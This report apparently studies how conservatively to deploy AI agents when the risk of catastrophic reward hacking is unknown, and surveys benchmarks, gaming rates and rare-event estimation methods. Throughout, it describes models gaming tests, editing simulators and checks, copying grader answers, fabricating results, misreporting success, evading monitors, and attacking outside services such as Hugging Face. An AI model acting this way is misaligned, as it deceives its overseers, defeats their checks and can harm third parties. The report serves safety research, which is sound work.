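# Choosing how conservative to make an AI system when the probability of catastrophic reward hacking is unknown

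## The decision and why its probability is missing

An AI agent is a program that receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a code editor or access to a company's servers, and carries out long sequences of actions without a person directing each one. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much freedom to give it. The decision is hardest in a novel deployment, where conditions differ from those in training and testing in ways that may matter, because the developer then has the least evidence about how the agent will behave.

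*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. A power utility has a coding agent maintain the software that manages an energy grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. Its score improves, but the danger of a catastrophic blackout grows. The paper compares the simulator edit to recently reported cases of agents modifying unit tests to raise their benchmark results.

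The utility has many options between handing over the whole codebase and doing without the agent. It could have an engineer approve every change, or allow only the kinds of edit that engineers have made before. It could also lock the threshold settings, but only if someone thinks of them as a risk. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer can usually patch any one failure after identifying it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Broader restrictions cover failures nobody has listed, but they also make the agent less useful. The utility can't weigh that loss against a blackout in the usual way because it doesn't know the probability of the blackout.

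### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

The grid agent's behaviour is an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective through behaviour the designers did not intend. The best-known real example involves the boat-racing game CoastRunners and is retold in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research. Researchers trained an agent to play the game using the in-game score as the reward, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

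Dharna and colleagues distinguish gaming that exploits a flawed score, as in the lagoon, from gaming that exploits a gap in the environment, such as a bug in a physics simulator. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and the grid agent does both. It loosens thresholds because the score counts outages, and it edits the simulator because nothing prevents it. Some researchers also use different terms depending on when the gaming happens. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what models learn in training and studies "deployment-time specification gaming" separately. In this report, "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are synonyms, and the gaming is catastrophic when its harm is very large compared with the benefit of the deployment.

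A system can also go wrong when its objective is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an "expert" bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It steered competently around obstacles but kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow its partner instead of finding the right order, and the two goals produced the same behaviour in training. Shah and colleagues distinguish this failure, called goal misgeneralization, from a failure of capability, which they produced by flipping the agent's view upside down.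 The agent then got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is usually much less harmful than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

A better score helps against specification gaming, while more varied training helps against misgeneralization. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. A restriction on what an agent may do can limit the damage from either problem, so a developer choosing restrictions does not have to know which one will occur.

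### What a conservative system does, and what it costs

The degree of conservatism is how strictly a developer limits a system to familiar, approved or low-impact behaviour. Stricter limits make the system less useful. One way to increase conservatism is to restrict the system to actions with precedent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that considers a set of models of the world and picks the policy with the best expected reward under the least favourable model in the set. A single parameter controls the size of the set. A larger set leads the agent to avoid more unfamiliar actions, because more of them look bad under at least one model.

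Such an agent has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. Deferring is itself a form of conservatism, as when the engineer approves every change to the grid software.

Developers can also make a system optimize less strongly. Marklund and colleagues list two common techniques: penalizing a model during training for drifting from the initial model, and stopping training early. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add blunter measures, including narrowing a system's knowledge to one domain, reducing the scope of its actions and letting it plan only over a short horizon.

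The drawbacks of these precautions tend to be greatest where the agent would have been most valuable. Scoring a system by its results is attractive because the designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but an agent confined to steps people have already taken is less likely to find it. Deferral takes up the mentor's time, and short horizons rule out long projects. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some intermediate amount of optimization can beat having no agent, even when the objective carries very little information about what the designer wants. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, gives the utility a reason to look for a middle setting but doesn't show how to find it.

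### Risk and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists speak of risk when the decision-maker knows the probabilities, as an insurer roughly does after decades of claims. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. In one intermediate case, someone can rank outcomes by likelihood without attaching numbers. The utility may be unable to do even that. It can list some ways for the agent to fail, but it cannot rank them with any confidence and has good reason to think the list is incomplete.

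Not everyone accepts this category. A Bayesian, who treats a probability as a degree of belief, may reply that the utility can always write down its best guess and act on it. That is true, but one engineer might guess one in a thousand and another one in ten million. If the evidence cannot settle which is closer, how tightly the utility restricts the agent will depend on whose guess it uses.

The missing number is a tail probability, the probability of a rare and extreme outcome, and there are no catastrophes from which to estimate it. Developers have seen incidents of reward hacking, but most examples in the literature are benign, as Marklund and colleagues note. Dharna and colleagues collected stories, often first-hand, but the collection has no count of the runs in which nothing odd happened, so it can't provide a rate. Controlled tests do produce rates, but they have other problems. *Assessing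 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that grades such experiments on their validity, judges a 2025 test of reasoning models by Bondarenko and colleagues sufficient only for a verdict of "weakly plausible". It also covers an experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions in under one percent of cases, and warns that such training conditions may not arise naturally. Even a perfect figure from a test like this would be a rate of gaming, while the utility needs the rate of catastrophic gaming, which is smaller by an unknown factor.

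Conditions also change between test and use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways when the company gave its own staff limited access to it. The existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks match those of real deployment in kind and length. It also found that better performance on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, though this is a company's account of its own model. OpenAI could build these evaluations only after the failures had happened, and a developer has no such failures to work from in a setting that nobody has tried yet.

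Shah and colleagues describe the general problem. Two versions of a model can score equally well on the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. Which version the developer gets depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies and partly on chance.

The last difficulty is that behaviour changes with capability. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulated worlds, an agent received reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster the more trees were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, until the reward reached a peak. The agent then stripped most of its environments bare and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. Anyone extrapolating from the reward curve just before the peak would have forecast further gains.

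Marklund and colleagues' argument rests on the claim that, under the conditions of their model, random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from competence. For example, a grid agent taking random actions would struggle to get a single code change accepted. The conditions are strong, and real systems may not meet them. But if the argument is even partly right, a clean record from last year's weaker agent is poor evidence about this year's agent, and adding new tools can have the same effect as switching to a new model.

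Bengio and colleagues also describe catastrophic risk from AI as extremely severe with unknown likelihood. They conclude that the precautionary principle applies, which means evaluating such risks carefully before taking them and not experimenting in potentially catastrophic ways. They cite surveys in which a large number of machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from creating superintelligence above 10 percent. Those estimates concern a different event, and the utility has no way to turn them into a probability about its own grid. The principle doesn't specify a degree of conservatism either. It calls for "sufficient caution", but the utility is still trying to work out how much caution is sufficient.

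### What a catastrophe is measured against

Even if the utility knew the probability, it would still need to know how much worse the bad outcome is than some reference point. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out several possible reference points.

Baseline value is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. For the utility, that is the grid as its present staff run it. Anything below baseline is a loss, but that includes a robot knocking over a vase, so the definition of catastrophe needs a second point to set the scale. The paper uses orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is the expected value of a sequence of states drawn from the simplest possible distribution, independently of the designer's preferences. Worst-case value, which is what a capable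 and malicious agent would achieve, is lower still.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate these values with the building game Minecraft. A player who has spent a long time building a city is about to bring in an AI helper. The player has a phobia of spiders and would rather have no city than one in which every structure looks like a giant spider. The baseline is the value of the city as the player keeps improving it. The orthogonal value is that of a world where the city is gone and only randomly arranged blocks or empty air remain. The worst-case value is that of the spider city. Marklund and colleagues think the worst case is the wrong reference point for misaligned AI, because the usual worry is that a system will wreck things as a by-product of some other goal. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but arguably still much better for them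 than deliberate torture.

Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B,

where B is baseline value and O is orthogonal value. At η = 0 this means doing no better than baseline; at η = 1 the agent has undone everything that separated the world from an arbitrary one. In a small grid-based example the authors calculate a baseline of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of zero, so performance there is half-catastrophic at 3.9 or below.

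The definition has several weaknesses. It makes sense only where baseline exceeds orthogonal value. "Simplest" depends on the programming language used to write the distribution down, and the argument that simple distributions are bad in Minecraft is informal, as the paper acknowledges. A more serious problem for this decision is that V is an average taken in advance over everything the designer is unsure of. Suppose that an agent in the small example has a 99 percent chance of reaching a value of 10 and a 1 percent chance of landing at zero. Its average is 9.9, well above baseline, so its performance is not catastrophic to any degree under the definition, despite the 1 percent chance of ruin. The definition therefore depends on a prior, a starting distribution over possible worlds and preferences. A developer who has no trustworthy prior can still use the reference points, but has to apply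 them to single outcomes.

The choice of reference point affects any rule based on worst cases. If leaving the agent switched off guarantees the baseline, a rule that compares only worst outcomes rejects every option that might end below the baseline, no matter how far below. The result therefore depends on which outcomes the developer considers possible. An engineer's approval may be enough to stop an agent that is merely chasing the wrong score, but it may not stop one that is trying to deceive the engineer, so allowing for malice gives approval-only deployment a terrible worst case. The size of a loss matters directly when the rule multiplies it by its probability. In most of the reinforcement learning literature, regret means the shortfall from the best achievable result, so an agent can have large regret and still leave everyone better off than before. These choices are part of framing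 the problem, as are the options, the ranges of the uncertain quantities and any requirement that the outcome has to meet.

### Five ways to choose

A developer who uses expected value averages the values of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and takes the option with the highest average. Under maximin, the developer takes the option whose worst case is best. Under minimax regret, the developer works out how far each option falls short of the best one in each state considered, and takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under info-gap, the developer starts from a best estimate and a stated requirement, and takes the option that still meets the requirement under the largest error in that estimate. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), analysts test the options in a model across many possible futures, find where each one fails, and revise the options in response.

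## How often AI systems have been seen to game their specifications

To estimate the unknown probability, the utility could start with the record of how often agents have gamed their specifications, though none of the figures concerns a power grid. That record grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Some researchers built tests with loopholes and counted how often models used them. Others looked for gaming in ordinary evaluations and in people's everyday work with coding agents.

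### Tests built to measure gaming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* covers eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model handles customer service and must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers count it as gaming if the model omits the link more often for a belligerent customer than for a friendly one. In another, a model working in sales can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In a data-entry task, the file that should contain the instructions for one item is empty, and a script checks only that every answer is present and correctly formatted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

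Every frontier model in the study gamed its specifications at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate and the two Claude models had the lowest. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models, each made up of a model and a version of it with extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The extra training raised the gaming rate in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. The 32 percent increase was in a pair whose starting model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, so the two models differed less in training. Some of the increase may reflect ability more than inclination, because the less trained models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to game it.

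When the researchers told models in the data-entry task to skip anything they couldn't solve, the gaming rate fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. A similar option worked less well in the coding tasks, where a model could pass one faulty automatic check only by writing wrong code. Forbidding the specific trick almost ended gaming in the sales setting but made less difference in coding. The researchers point out that a developer in a real deployment usually wouldn't know which tricks to forbid. The utility has the same problem when it lists possible failures.

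*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer jobs, such as searching server logs or building a small machine learning system. Every job could be done honestly, and the loopholes were ones that common test set-ups leave open. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to filter a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. After finding that the checker never opened the model file, it submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

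Gaming rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate for o3 was 11.8 percent. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but a different final stage of training, gamed in only 0.6 percent of cases. R1-Zero's rate was 23 times as high, which Thaman links to its heavy use of reinforcement learning. In the eight-setting study, the related model R1 gamed only 56 percent more often than DeepSeek-V3. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, but the two results differ so much that neither can reliably predict how such training would affect another system.

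Thaman then closed the more obvious loopholes by putting grading files out of reach, checking each step and randomizing intermediate results. The gaming rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models completed 82.8 percent of tasks afterwards, against 83.2 percent before, a difference that could easily be chance. The 6.5 percent is hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models, which average about 4.6 percent, so the size of the drop is more informative than its starting point. Restrictions with so little effect on task completion are attractive whichever decision rule the utility uses. But they cover only the loopholes that somebody thought to close, and Thaman expects the benefits to shrink as models find subtler ones.

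The benchmark also has harder versions of the tasks, with the same loopholes but longer honest solutions, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models gamed more often on these versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from zero to 1.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 from zero to 1.2 percent, while R1-Zero reached 22.3 percent. Neither Claude model's increase is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across all 13 models is. The two Claude models had so few trials on the standard tasks that their true rate there could have been as high as 1.3 percent. In multi-step jobs, gaming also rose sharply at the fifth step, the first one where the agent couldn't check its own result. An agent that maintains a grid would do a lot of this kind of work.

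In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes so that a program could record every use of one without relying on a human's or another model's judgment. Twelve models played 21 text-based games with access to files that held the solution, buggy game code, or the opponent's instructions, depending on the game. Average rates of specification gaming ranged from 8.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

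The type of loophole mattered even more than the model. On average, models tampered with the opponent's instructions in 3.8 percent of sessions and exploited the bug in 34.8 percent. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28 percent of its sessions. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. They also found that in a series of ten games with a continuous memory, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, so the ten games are far from independent trials. Planting loopholes makes cheating easier to count, but the resulting rates don't measure how often similar loopholes occur in real work.

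### Gaming in ordinary evaluations and real use

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes gaming that METR, a nonprofit, came across while measuring how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. The model o3 gamed in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one task. This may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder. METR knows of only one comparable case among the people it paid to attempt its tasks, even though they earned more for higher scores.

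Changing the instructions did little to stop o3 from gaming one of METR's tasks. METR tried several instructions, with 20 runs for each, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the results. The model planned to game the task in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, and in 80 percent when they included "Please do not cheat." The figure was 95 percent when the instructions asked for methods the task's designer likely intended, and 70 percent when they said that the code would support research on Alzheimer's disease. A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so the ranking of the instructions means little, but none of them came close to stopping the behaviour. METR nevertheless described the cheating it had seen as "relatively benign (if annoying)", because it was obvious to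 anyone who looked at the code.

A year later METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in the same set-up. It published no figure for the rate, but it did show how cheating affected its estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. In its documentation for the model, quoted by the trade magazine R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

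In June 2026 Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, published results from an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs that developers have since fixed (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). In 63 percent of its successful solutions, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. The share of all attempts would be lower. It's debatable whether this is always gaming, since an engineer who finds a published fix has done the job. The behaviour is a problem mainly because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can solve the bug itself.

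Evidence from everyday use is thinner. *SWE-chat* is a public dataset of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents for their own projects. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a study that looked in these sessions for "overselling", where an agent misreports its success, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens a check on its own work. Rogero reports that both were common and that nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Of all the figures, this one is closest to the utility's situation, since an agent that edits a simulator to keep passing its tests is evading a monitor. But an agent can skip a review out of haste without gaming any score, and a serious incident in an open-source project is still far less severe than a blackout.

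Gaming has also done harm outside the company running the test. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked several victims, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks. The models were apparently trying to cheat on tests. METR fairly described the reward hacking it saw in 2025 as "relatively benign", but that no longer describes all the effects of reward hacking.

### Whether more capable models game more often

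Rogero lists several studies that disagree on whether more capable models game their specifications more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, more capable models also generally gamed more, but the exception was Claude. On SpecBench, which tests longer coding projects, the more capable models gamed less. The eight-setting study found that the same model gamed somewhat more at higher reasoning effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of the six models.

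Differences in training seem to matter at least as much as ability. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but o3 gamed the standard versions in 11.8 percent of cases and Opus never did. In the games Roth and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won about equally often when they weren't cheating, but Sonnet's gaming rate was 9.5 percent and GLM's was 25.9 percent.

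Task difficulty may account for part of the disagreement. When Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models cheated more, as they had on Thaman's harder tasks. On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger model gets stuck less often and so has less reason to cheat, but it is also better at finding loopholes. Either effect could be larger, depending on the test. But people usually buy a stronger agent to give it harder work, so a low gaming rate on last year's tasks is weak evidence that the rate will be low on next year's. Rogero argues that gaming becomes more sophisticated as models improve, but is less confident about its frequency.

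### From a rate of gaming to a rate of catastrophe

Suppose that the utility wanted to use o3 and looked up its gaming rate. Three of these sources give one, or rather several.

| Source | Setting | Gaming rate for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | HCAST tasks | 0.7% |
| METR | One RE-Bench task | 100% |
| Thaman | Standard tasks | 11.8% |
| Thaman | Harder versions | 19.6% |
| Roth and colleagues | Access to the opponent's instructions | 0% |
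| Roth and colleagues | Game code with a planted bug | 35% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR's come from an earlier version of o3 and Roth and colleagues count sessions of several games. But no adjustment for these differences would make the figures similar. An average over the rows would mostly reflect which tasks the researchers chose, and the utility has no good reason to think its grid resembles the tasks in one row more than those in another.

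The rates also depend on how researchers search for failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, studied simulated sabotage and fraud rather than gaming, but their warnings apply here too. They deliberately looked for bad behaviour and adjusted the details of their scenarios to particular models, so a high rate can reflect a successful search, and a low one may only mean that nobody found the set-up that would trigger the behaviour in that model. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models.

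Some gaming also goes undetected. When METR compared its two methods for detecting gaming on the same runs, each missed at least one real case that the other caught. Thaman treats the benchmark's rates as lower bounds for the same reason. METR says it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

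Real incidents are even harder to turn into a rate. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one event among all of OpenAI's test runs, or one among all the months in which companies have tested capable agents, and these give very different rates. The agents were working together, so their runs weren't independent. The list of incidents is also incomplete. Rogero says OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of its internal systems for more than two months before the company noticed.

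Uncertainty about how often gaming ends in catastrophe matters even more than uncertainty about the gaming rate. Suppose a hypothetical grid agent does 1,000 jobs a year and games 100 of them. If one case of gaming in a thousand causes a blackout, and the cases are independent, the chance of a blackout is about 10 percent a year. If it is one in a million, the chance is about 0.01 percent. Disagreement about how often gaming leads to disaster can therefore change the estimated yearly risk by a factor of about a thousand, and none of these studies measured that frequency. Better tests might show whether the agent games 5 or 10 percent of its jobs, but that would change the estimate only by a factor of about two. Statistical methods for extrapolating from tests to rare failures are meant to reduce the larger uncertainty.

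In 2026 developers and evaluators had to act without knowing the probability of catastrophic reward hacking. In early July a system crash alerted OpenAI to the two months of exploitation. According to Rogero, the company withdrew the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face came soon after. Continuing after a patch makes sense on expected value if the patch makes a repeat unlikely enough, but a developer following maximin would probably have stopped. With its long-running model, OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures and then restored limited access, which looks more like Robust Decision Making. METR had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, which is a question about capability rather than gaming. With estimates running from 11 to more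 than 270 hours, it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model could not. This is similar to info-gap because the conclusion had to hold despite a very large error in the estimate, but METR didn't calculate how large an error would overturn it. These resemblances are loose, and the organisations may have reasoned differently.

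## Attempts to estimate rare failures statistically

The utility has no agent-caused blackouts to count, but it may still be able to estimate how likely one is. Statisticians can set an upper limit on the rate of an event that has never happened. Since 2024, researchers have also developed ways to estimate how often a language model produces outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Each method needs something the utility may not have, such as test jobs that resemble the real ones.

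### Counting clean trials

Suppose the grid agent completes n independent test jobs without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n, the value at which this chance equals 5 percent. After a thousand jobs without a serious failure, the upper bound is therefore still about 0.003.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how they began reporting upper bounds for complications that had not yet occurred. The exact formula, which *CORE-RL* (2026) applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning, is 1 − δ^(1/n), with δ = 0.05 for a 95 percent bound. The difference between the rule and the exact formula matters only in small samples. The evaluation protocol in *Refuse, Decompose,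 Refresh* (2026) produced no false positives among 20 components, for which the exact bound is 0.139 and the rule of three gives 0.15.

At a failure rate of 0.003, an agent that does 1,000 jobs a year would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one failure each year. The utility would need about 300,000 clean test jobs to bring the bound on that yearly chance down to 1 percent. The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but a clean record can't show that.

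Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, and the tester thinks both equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate should fall only from 50 to about 44 percent. Clean results are much more informative about common failures. To rule out a rate of 1 percent, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5 percent. But if the tester can run at most 100,000 trials and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even clean results on every trial can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

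A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones needs far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team trying to provoke harmful behaviour succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But the team has to know those two percentages, and the utility has no collection of safe and unsafe grid agents to measure them on.

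All these calculations assume independent trials, but the trials behind published results often aren't independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined cases in which AI developers had reported zero or near-zero failures or successes. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula. Trials of a grid agent with a memory would also be dependent, as they were in Roth and colleagues' series of games. Missed failures also raise the upper bound on the failure rate. If the utility's checks catch only half of the serious failures, the bound after a thousand apparently clean jobs is 0.006.

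### What new conditions do to the bound

In a novel deployment, the failure rate may be higher than in the tests by some factor k. The bound from 1,000 clean trials becomes 0.003k, which is 0.03 if k is 10 and 0.3 if k is 100. Once k exceeds about 333, the bound is above 1 and rules out nothing. More testing under the old conditions lowers the 0.003 but gives no information about k.

Even a small share of unfamiliar jobs can limit how far testing lowers the bound on the failure rate. Suppose 99 percent of the agent's jobs resemble the tests and the other 1 percent are unlike anything in them. The utility knows nothing about the failure rate on those unfamiliar jobs, so it must allow for all of them failing. Its overall bound is then about 0.013, and more testing on the familiar jobs cannot bring it below 0.01.

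### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) define this kind of problem precisely in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and call it low probability estimation. Given a model, an exact description of the inputs it will receive, and a yes-or-no property of its output, the task is to estimate how often the output has that property when random sampling would almost never produce an example.

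Their motive was partly that an input that hardly ever occurs in training can become common in use, for instance because someone chooses it deliberately. They also consider a model that checks for signs of deployment and behaves well only in training. For that case, they suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model could receive, and estimating the chance of catastrophe on that distribution.

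Wu and Hilton tested only small language models, with one, two or four layers, and looked only at single output tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They ran more than four billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type to find tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities with only about 65,000 model runs.

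One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then weights each result to correct for the alteration. The other, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the rare output. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling only works if it finds some inputs that trigger the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to work out by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling would also fail for an agent whose bad behaviour has a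 trigger that is equally hard to find.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) moved from single tokens to whole passages, but it used a small model trained on children's stories and estimated how often that model wrote something very hard to read. The paper describes the field as "still in its infancy".

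### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size commercial models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt can be risky even if it has never produced a bad answer. The same prompt sent 1,000 times may get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the frequency of bad answers to a prompt its elicitation probability.

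They first measure this probability, p, for every prompt in a test set and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For any score, let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that the logarithm of this share will fall in roughly a straight line among the highest scores. This is the pattern of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes for extremes. Jones and colleagues fit the line

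log S(ψ) = aψ + b

to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast a deployment with n prompts, they extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n and convert that score back into a probability. The result is a forecast for the riskiest prompt among the n.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and checked them against much larger samples. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, so the results are weaker evidence about harmful answers in general. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

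Across all the settings tested for the riskiest prompt, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer using a single forecast wouldn't know whether it was among that 28 percent.

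The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate makes a deployment look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to the whole test set. The simpler method gives most weight to ordinary prompts, which are a poor guide to the extreme ones.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to an agent's. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. The forecast probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the harder cases, where no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely choice. The researchers warn that a model's choice between two written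 answers may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution, as the 900 and the 90,000 prompts did. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they point out that attackers adapt and that users take models into new settings. The method could therefore help the utility extrapolate from a trial of 900 maintenance jobs to 90,000 similar ones, but not to jobs on a new type of substation.

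### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different part of the problem, how much sampling it takes to measure a small probability for even one prompt. The paper first shows that ordinary tests, which sample one answer per request, miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with safety training, answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

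To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model. They add a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sample k answers from this version, and another model judges which are harmful. The estimate is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and q is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose that a particular harmful answer has a probability of one in ten under the unsafe version and one in 100,000 under the original. Each time it appears, it counts as only one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer.

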